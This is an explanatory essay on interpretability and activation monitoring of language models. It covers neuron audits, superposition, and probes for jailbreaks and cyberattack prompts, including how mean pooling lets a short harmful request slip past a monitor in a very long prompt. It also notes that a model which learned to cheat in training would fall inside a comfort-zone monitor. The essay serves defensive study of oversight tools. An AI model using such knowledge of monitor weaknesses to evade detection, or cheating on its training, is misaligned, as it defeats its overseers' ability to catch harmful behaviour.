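The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) describes the evidence in *推翻一切！* (2026): pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects have the opposite effect. A second famous example seemed to show a network storing its car concept across dog neurons, from which later neurons would retrieve it. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination. He blames the hard-to-interpret neurons in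 InceptionV1's last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. In a network with the same size and training data but architectural improvements from later models, he finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader version of one concept, rather than several unrelated concepts as the superposition hypothesis would suggest. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against superposition in that layer, though perhaps less strongly than it seems. Elhage's toy networks also stopped using overlapping directions when concepts were common, and curves occur in almost every photograph,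 so rarer concepts would make a stronger test.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which separately counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of weights.

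The figures from 2023 were far lower. Anthropic's researchers gave the neurons in a small one-layer model interpretability scores out of 14. The median score was 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

The 2% and 90% figures are not on the same scale, because the models, tools, criteria and unit of counting all changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Someone counting whole neurons might call it mixed, while someone counting its positive and negative poles separately could record two clean entries. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles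 are clean in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things, each related to the one before. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, the things that share a neuron would be an arbitrary set, but here someone who follows the neuron's history can see why they belong together. This helps a person trying to understand the network more than it helps an automatic monitor, which will still give a false alarm on "do it yourself" if it treats the neuron as a detector for "iy".

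The share of clean neurons also depends on the auditor's criteria. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it represents one concept if only strong activations count and several related concepts otherwise. The share can also depend on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one concept. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, looking at strong activations, and estimated that closer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

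### The companion paper and its critics

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports more exact tests on one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each forward pass, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts (the blocks it selects for each token) to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, but some were polysemantic, with no dominant role.

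AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a description such as "Colorado" is enough to separate text about Colorado from random text, whereas a monitor has to separate text about Colorado from text about Utah. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues disabled neurons and substituted activations predicted from the neurons' descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

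inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the sparsity result holds in other models. Across 23 open models, the test measured how many of its strongest neurons a model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models too, from 1.4-fold in Granite to sixfold in Qwen3. A symbol table for the largest Gemma 3 would therefore have over six times as many entries in use on one token as there were variables in Zeller's snapshot of the GNU C compiler. This doesn't refute the claim that most poles have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

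Other objections concern what the audits leave out. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that the results depend on the texts used, and asks for tests on jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training), gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This matters for oversight because the inputs that cause trouble are often unlike ordinary text. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, since someone may know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the network combines them to reach a decision.

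A neuron's effects can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, which is based on what makes it fire, does not mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still distributed across neurons, since making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

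Superposition could exist elsewhere in a network even if every neuron had a single meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not among MLP neurons, where the interference would be too damaging. Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions support the expectation about the residual stream. Each of its about 459,000 MLP neurons adds its own vector to a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so those vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Reading the neurons may therefore give cleaner values than reading the stream, but there would be many more values to read.

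### Concepts that need more than one direction

Networks represent some concepts in more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. By editing the activations, they showed that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

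Suppose the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. A direction that points at Monday gives these readings:

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A watchpoint for Monday still works with a threshold of 0.8, but the reading alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. To recover the day, an engineer needs a reading along a second, perpendicular direction, and then the angle between Monday's direction and the vector the two readings form. A program's symbol table would record this in the variable's type, since the address holds a point on a circle rather than a single number. Seven autoencoder features, one for each day, would identify the day but would not show that Sunday comes just before Monday.

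Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discusses such shapes, called concept manifolds, in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thinks they generalise the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions, rather than refute it. On this view, a line is the simplest shape a concept can take. An investigator who tests only for lines could wrongly conclude that a concept with a more complicated shape is missing.

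### When training moves an address

Compilers write a new symbol table each time they build a program, so it doesn't matter if a variable moves. Training a network doesn't update the table of where its concepts are stored. If a developer trains the same network again from different random weights, there is no reason to expect a direction found in the first version to mean anything in the second. As the rotation described earlier shows, many different arrangements of the residual stream give identical outputs, and the training objective favours none of them.

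Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, starts from the old arrangement and may preserve much of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This suggests that labels may stay valid across updates, but no particular label is guaranteed to. After every update, an engineer would have to recheck the labels a monitor depends on.

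Addresses can also differ between layers of one model. In their first article, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The tuned lens needs a separate correction for each layer, which suggests that the agreement is only approximate.

### Which tools need which kind of address

An engineer can pause a model, or copy a whole activation vector from one run into another, by specifying only a layer and a token. Neither operation requires knowing where a concept is stored.

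A watchpoint for a known concept needs a readable direction. Whether that direction involves one neuron or 4,000 matters little, as long as interference rarely pushes the reading across the threshold. Single-meaning neurons would mainly save the work of collecting labelled examples. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

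An assertion that relates several concepts needs a reliable reading of each, because one wrong reading can make a sound rule fail or a broken one pass. Searching for a fault that nobody has anticipated is harder because it requires something close to a full symbol table. Clean neurons would help most with this kind of search. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

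Changing only one variable requires directions that do not overlap. In the three-concept example, adding 1 to the strength of A lowers the readings of B and C by 0.5 each. In 4,096 dimensions, the same edit would typically shift any one unrelated reading by only 1/64, but it would shift nearly all of them. Single-meaning neurons do not entirely remove this problem, because their outputs are still added together in the residual stream.

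## Watchpoints: probes that track one concept

An engineer can watch `in_quote` just by naming it, because the symbol table holds its address, but researchers who want to watch a concept in a language model first have to use examples to find a direction for it in the model's activations. They collect inputs in which the concept is present and inputs in which it is absent, and train a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe then computes a score at every token, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

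### Building a probe

Labels are easiest to produce when they don't depend on the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes to detect falsehoods using statements whose truth or falsity follows from the surrounding text, so the same examples work for any competent model. To label a lie about a model's own beliefs, a researcher would first need evidence of what that model believed.

The researcher runs the model on every example and saves the activations from one layer, often one near the middle. This gives a vector xⱼ for each token j. The probe has a list of weights w and a constant b, and its score for the token is

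sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

In the simplest design, the score S for a whole text is the average of its token scores, and a standard function converts S into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples that contain the concept and close to 0 for the rest. With the usual measure of error, a training step on one example changes the weights as follows:

w ← w + η (ℓ − p) x̄

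Here ℓ is the label (1 or 0), x̄ is the average of the example's activation vectors, and η is a small step size. Suppose the probe is learning to detect harmful prompts and gives a prompt a 0.3 probability of being harmful. If the prompt is harmful, the probe's weights move towards x̄ by an amount proportional to 0.7. If it is harmless, they move away by an amount proportional to 0.3. The language model's weights do not change.

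Finally, the developer sets the threshold, using examples kept out of training. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and the right balance depends largely on how rare the harmful cases are.

Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring a token takes 4,096 multiplications, about one two-millionth of the number of weights in the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

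A probe's score is less trustworthy than a variable's value. Other concepts can interfere with the score, and a poor choice of training examples can make the probe track the wrong concept. Training finds whatever best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, so if the harmful examples happen to be longer, the probe may measure length. A debugger watching `in_quote` doesn't have this problem, because it reads that variable directly. Rounding matters less, since it rarely changes a probe's classification of identical text.

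### Combining the scores of many tokens

Labels usually describe a whole prompt or conversation, while a probe scores single tokens, so developers need a rule for combining the scores, known as pooling. Combining tokens recovers signals that no single position retains. Developers could instead read only the last token, whose activations carry information from earlier ones, but that information is compressed and filtered, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. Scoring every token also lets an investigator colour the text by score and see which passage triggered the probe, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

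For a text of n tokens, the common rules are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Moving average | the largest eⱼ, where eⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) eⱼ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 |
| Attention | (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ), where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) |
| Maximum | the largest sⱼ |

In the attention rule, q is a second list of trained weights, which determines how much each token counts.

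The choice of rule matters most in long texts. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful request 20 tokens long. Each token of the request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the alarm threshold is 0. The mean is (20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000 = −0.988, so a monitor that uses the mean misses the request. The next table compares the rules on this prompt, on a version with a million tokens, and on a harmless prompt in which a single token scores +5 by accident. It assumes α = 0.5 and an attention probe that gives each +5 token 1,000 times the weight of any other token. The last row shows the highest mean score of any ten neighbouring tokens.

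| Rule | 20 harmful tokens in 10,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention | 3.0 | −0.88 | −0.45 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Largest mean of ten | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

The attention probe works at 10,000 tokens but fails at a million, because the small weights of the harmless tokens add up. Taking the maximum score catches the request at any length, but a single harmless token above the threshold sets off a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum would wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts with 10,000 tokens and 63% of those with a million. Averaging over ten tokens avoids these false alarms as long as high scores from harmless tokens are isolated. In this example, two high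 scores within the same ten tokens would be enough to set one off.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use similar smoothing during training. They average the probe's scores over a sliding window, so that content counts as harmful only if the scores stay high for several tokens. Because each label covers a whole exchange, an ordinary training objective would push the probe to flag the innocent opening of an exchange that turns harmful later. Their objective gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless.

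### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared these rules on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect prompts that ask the model for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because requests to attack a system closely resemble requests to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

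The training set was small, with 3,175 examples. Nearly all were short prompts, and 41 were multi-turn conversations that built up to an attack. The test sets were deliberately different. Ordinary traffic came from one Google product in training and another in testing. The tests also included harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by attaching code from public repositories to a normal request. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before, after or among the code. Except for one probe trained on long prompts for comparison, the probes had to generalise from short inputs to long ones.

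For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They also used these data to set the threshold, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The new designs first pass each token's activations through a small two-layer network, which turns xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. MultiMax then uses several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up their maximum scores:

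S = maxⱼ(v₁ · yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H · yⱼ)

Each head can pick out a different token, so the score can combine several kinds of evidence from across the prompt. The rolling-mean design takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the largest average. A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own.

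The last column below is a weighted average that also covers multi-turn conversations, disguised attacks and harmless security questions.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
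| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
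| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

The results on long prompts match the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks. The moving average caught nearly all of them but flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts. The rolling-mean probe did well on both attacks and harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. AlphaEvolve's probe is a weaker test of generalisation because the search received feedback on some long prompts.

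These results may understate how well linear probes can work. Kramár and colleagues had tuned the training procedure for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, which has the same form. But even with better weights, harmless tokens would still have diluted the mean.

The study describes its best probes as comparable to the language models Flash and Pro, and as better in one caption. In the main results, both language models have a slightly lower weighted error than the probes, though the uncertainty is large. The difference in cost is much clearer. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed, while a language model has to read the whole prompt again. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

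No design did best on every test. Both probes and language models were less reliable when an attack developed over several turns or was disguised, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor. They studied only prompts, so the results don't show how well a probe could interrupt an answer halfway through.

### Spending more computation on harder inputs

Developers can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade. Prompts that score below the probe's lower threshold are treated as harmless, those above its upper threshold are treated as harmful, and only those in between go to the language model. One of Google DeepMind's cascades had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A cascade can outperform the language model because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. The researchers used test results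 to pick the best of many thresholds, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

Anthropic also uses two stages. In an early version, Cunningham and colleagues had a small language model screen all exchanges and pass about 10% to a larger one. Because the first stage only passes exchanges to the second, its false alarms use some computation but do not block anyone. The production system uses a linear probe as the first stage. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the extra computation is about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's previous classifiers.

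The additional work can also happen inside the probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe on the average activation vector and add terms to its score. The first added term multiplies activations in pairs, so it can detect combinations in which neither activation means much on its own. The next multiplies them in threes, and so on up to fives. They train one term at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the score remains usable if the calculation stops early. For each prompt, the monitor computes the linear score and converts it to a probability p. If p is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ, the monitor stops. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again.

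The tests used WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On four language models, the full probe, which uses every term, scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points out of 100 higher than the linear probe. Stopping early often gave about the same result as using every term, with only slightly more computation than the linear probe. These gains are small compared with the effect of new data. On Gemma 3, the full probe scored 98.3 on held-out examples from the training set but 88.9 on the separate test set.

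The explicit terms also show how much each pair of neurons contributed to a verdict. For one prompt about nuclear weapons, the total score was 18.11 and the leading pairs added only 0.005 each, so this breakdown is exact but not very informative.

If a system stops whenever its first, less compute-intensive stage is confident, the stronger stage can't correct that stage's confident errors. For example, a first stage that averages over all tokens could confidently classify a long prompt containing a short attack as harmless, even though the stronger stage should check such prompts.

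### What a probe's accuracy proves

Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe may predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations either because the activations represent grammar or because the probe has memorised the usual answer for each word. To distinguish these explanations, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech categories and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels, which they called a control task. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising words, so they defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

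Their results for ELMo, an early language model, show why accuracy is not enough:

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer does almost as well on a meaningless task. Its success is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective.

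*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain information about randomly assigned labels. A model's activations record which word it is reading, and that word determines the label. High accuracy on a control task may therefore partly reflect how clearly the activations identify words.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. They compared the two sets by AUROC, the probability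 that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 real probes scored higher than the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

A safety monitor needs the same test, for example with labels shuffled among prompts of similar length or topic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

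A linear probe's failure to find a concept is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read. For example, each day has its own point on the circle of weekdays, but a linear probe, which uses a direction and a threshold, can only separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest. A linear probe using only the circle could not separate Monday and Thursday from the other days.

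### Information that a model contains but may not use

The value of `in_quote` determines which line of `strip_markup` runs next, but the information a probe decodes from the activations may have little effect on what the model does.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested whether models use the information that probes can read from them. It studied two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets, such as `([{}])`. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Probes could partly read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely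 separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

The experiment shows that the model can work without the particular directions the probe found. The model may still use depth, since other edits suggested that the attention block uses it to determine where to attend.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is many more than chance would produce. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers.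 Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe list changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%.

The 13% is unsurprising, since one of the lists selects features for their effect on the answer. The 6% is more informative because it means that many of the features the probe weighs most heavily have little influence on what the model says. The edits mostly turned "true" into "false", regardless of which was correct, so they did not make the model more honest.

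A probe can be right when the model is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on questions that a model had answered incorrectly, and the probe recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper concludes that the model had the information but did not use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to this kind of inference. A model might always rank option A first, while its score for option B rises and falls with the right answer. A probe could then be right on every question the model gets wrong, even though the information has reached the model's final scores without changing which option comes first.

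A monitor can detect a behaviour without reading its cause. If deception reliably leaves a trace in the activations, the monitor can raise an alarm from that trace even if the model never uses it. But in that case the deception doesn't depend on the trace, so a new kind of input or further training could produce one without the other. Changing the trace would also be unlikely to make the model honest.

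### How much the original run adds

People who monitor activations hope to learn something the text alone doesn't show. But much of what a monitor detects might come from the model reading the conversation, in which case any later run on the same text would work almost as well. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October.

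In the main task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The user added a hint about the preferred answer. A monitor had to determine from the run with the hint whether the model would have answered differently without it. The monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a set of small additions to the model's own weights, switched on only after the conversation ended. It could use the saved state of every layer.

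The researchers trained one monitor on the original run and others on altered runs of the same model. In one alteration, another model paraphrased the prompt. Another kept the wording but put the whole conversation inside a single message. The last kept the wording and layout but added an instruction describing the conversation as a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor and of a simple baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative.

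| Monitor's source | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased prompt | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Preference between answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run helped in every model and in a second task about hidden instructions to a coding agent, but its lead over the best altered run was never more than 0.014. A separate test showed that the monitors could read internal state. They could tell from the activations alone whether the researchers had added or subtracted a random vector.

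Paraphrasing hurt the monitors' performance much more than replaying the same words. One reason may be that a paraphrase can change the model's behaviour. In some cases, the hint would have changed the model's answer under one wording but not the other. Every monitor did worse on these cases, and the simple baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor trained on the original run still did best, often by a wider margin than usual. Access to the original computation therefore seems most valuable where a model's behaviour is sensitive to small changes, although Oldfield and colleagues do not explain what the monitor detects in that computation.

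These tasks had only two possible answers, and the models gave them without written reasoning, so the original run might matter more or less for behaviour that develops over a long task. When the researchers fed the exact prompt and answer back through the model, monitors trained on the reconstructed state did almost as well as those trained on the live one. A developer who has saved the exact tokens therefore loses very little by investigating an alarm afterwards.

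## Assertions: invariants inferred from data and rules written by people

A watchpoint reports a value that somebody must then judge, while an assertion checks the value against a condition set in advance. Zeller knew what the variables in `strip_markup` were for, so he could write `assert in_tag or not in_quote` directly. When nobody has written rules, a tool can look for conditions that held in every correct run and propose them as assertions. Researchers have tried both approaches on neural networks.

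### Invariants from correct runs

Daikon is the best-known tool for inferring such conditions in ordinary programs. It reports likely invariants, properties that held at a certain point in the program in every run it observed. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples such as a variable that is constant, is never zero or stays within a range (a ≤ x ≤ b). Daikon fills in a fixed library of such templates with the program's variables and discards any that fail in an observed run. Programmers can turn the remaining invariants into assertions.

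Suppose someone runs the correct version of `strip_markup` on `foo`, `<b>foo</b>` and `<i>foo</i>`. A detector could infer that the result is never longer than the input, which is true for every input. It could also infer that the result always has three characters, which happens to be true in these tests. As an assertion, that second condition would give a false alarm on `<b>hello</b>`.

Coincidences like this are common. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) inspected a sample of the invariants that Daikon inferred for real Java projects and found that 76% held in the observed runs but not in general. Their own tool, Oca, uses a language model to propose conditions from the source code, then tests them against runs as Daikon does. The corresponding figure for Oca was 18%. For a method that converts data from one type to another, Oca found that data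 already of the right type is returned unchanged, while Daikon found only that the method does not change one particular field. Tests based on Oca's conditions exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, compared with 4 for tests based on Daikon's.

*SemLoc* (2026) compares the two kinds of condition for locating faults. Conditions written by language models ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's, although Daikon supplied 78 conditions per program and the language models only 3.4. The language models had an advantage because they also saw the failing tests, while Daikon generalised from the passing ones. Still, adding Daikon's conditions to those of one language model lowered that model's score from 38.4% to 31.1%, because the extra conditions failed in places unrelated to the fault.

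Oca and the language models in *SemLoc* benefit from source code that names its concepts. A trained network has no such code, so tools that infer invariants for networks work more like Daikon. They fill in a fixed form of rule from observed activations.

### On-off patterns and the comfort zone

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built such a tool for image classifiers. It monitors one ReLU layer near the output, where each neuron is either on (above 0) or off (exactly 0), and records the layer's state as a string of ones and zeros.

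After training, the engineer runs the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, the monitor stores the pattern in a set for that image's class. When the network later classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the set for the predicted class. If it isn't, the monitor warns that nothing in training supports the decision.

Exact matching would set off too many warnings, so Cheng and colleagues widen each set. They use the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two patterns differ. The comfort zone of a class contains every pattern within distance γ of a stored one. Take a layer of three neurons with one stored pattern, 001. To widen the set by 1, the software lets each digit in turn take either value:

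| Digit left free | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| First | 001, 101 |
| Second | 001, 011 |
| Third | 001, 000 |

The comfort zone at γ = 1 combines the three rows, giving {001, 101, 011, 000}. The pattern 111 differs from 001 in two places, so it still sets off a warning.

The zone grows quickly with layer size. With 40 neurons, a single stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns at γ = 2. Cheng and colleagues therefore store the zone as a binary decision diagram instead of a list. The diagram tests one neuron at a time, with one branch for 0 and another for 1, until it reaches "in the zone" or "not in the zone". Patterns share the rest of a path when their remaining digits need the same tests, which saves space, and a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. In practice these diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers just the neurons with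 the most influence on the predicted class. Each MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,300 neurons, so a diagram could cover less than 2% of one block.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. They report how many images the monitor flagged and how many of those were errors. The share of all errors that the monitor caught follows from these figures:

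errors caught = (share of images flagged × share of flagged images that were errors) / error rate

At γ = 0, this gives 0.0766 × 0.1070 / 0.0119 = 0.69.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network makes 119 errors per 10,000 images. The unwidened monitor gives 766 warnings and catches 82 of the errors. At γ = 2, the widened monitor gives 60 warnings and catches 19. Cheng and colleagues point out that the widened monitor rarely gives warnings and that nearly a third of them concern real errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors.

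On a set of German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign. Widening it from 0 to 3 cut the share of images flagged from 32.92% to 4.58% and raised the share of errors among the flagged images from 10.13% to 54.54%.

### A guaranteed report of novelty

Cheng and colleagues call their warnings a "sure guarantee", unlike a trained detector's results, which are only probably correct. The comfort zone contains every stored pattern, so a pattern outside it cannot have come from any correctly classified training image of that class. Cheng and colleagues expect this certainty to make the monitor easier to certify for uses such as self-driving cars.

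The guarantee is about the training record, though, and does not directly establish whether the network is right. On MNIST at γ = 2, 41 of the 60 warnings concerned digits that the network had classified correctly. For example, the network can correctly classify an oddly written 7 that produces a new pattern. Errors can also produce familiar patterns, because a pattern records whether each neuron is on but not how strongly. Two images can activate the same 40 neurons in different proportions and be assigned to different classes. Similarly, the violation of a Daikon invariant proves that the program did something it had not done in the observed runs, which may be because of a fault or just an input that nobody tested.

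This limits how well such monitors can catch faults that a model has learned. If a language model learned to cheat during training, a monitor built from its training runs would also store the patterns that accompany cheating, and cheating would fall inside the comfort zone. Cheng and colleagues could leave out misclassified images because MNIST includes the right answers, but someone would have to find and label cheating before it could be left out.

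### Boxes

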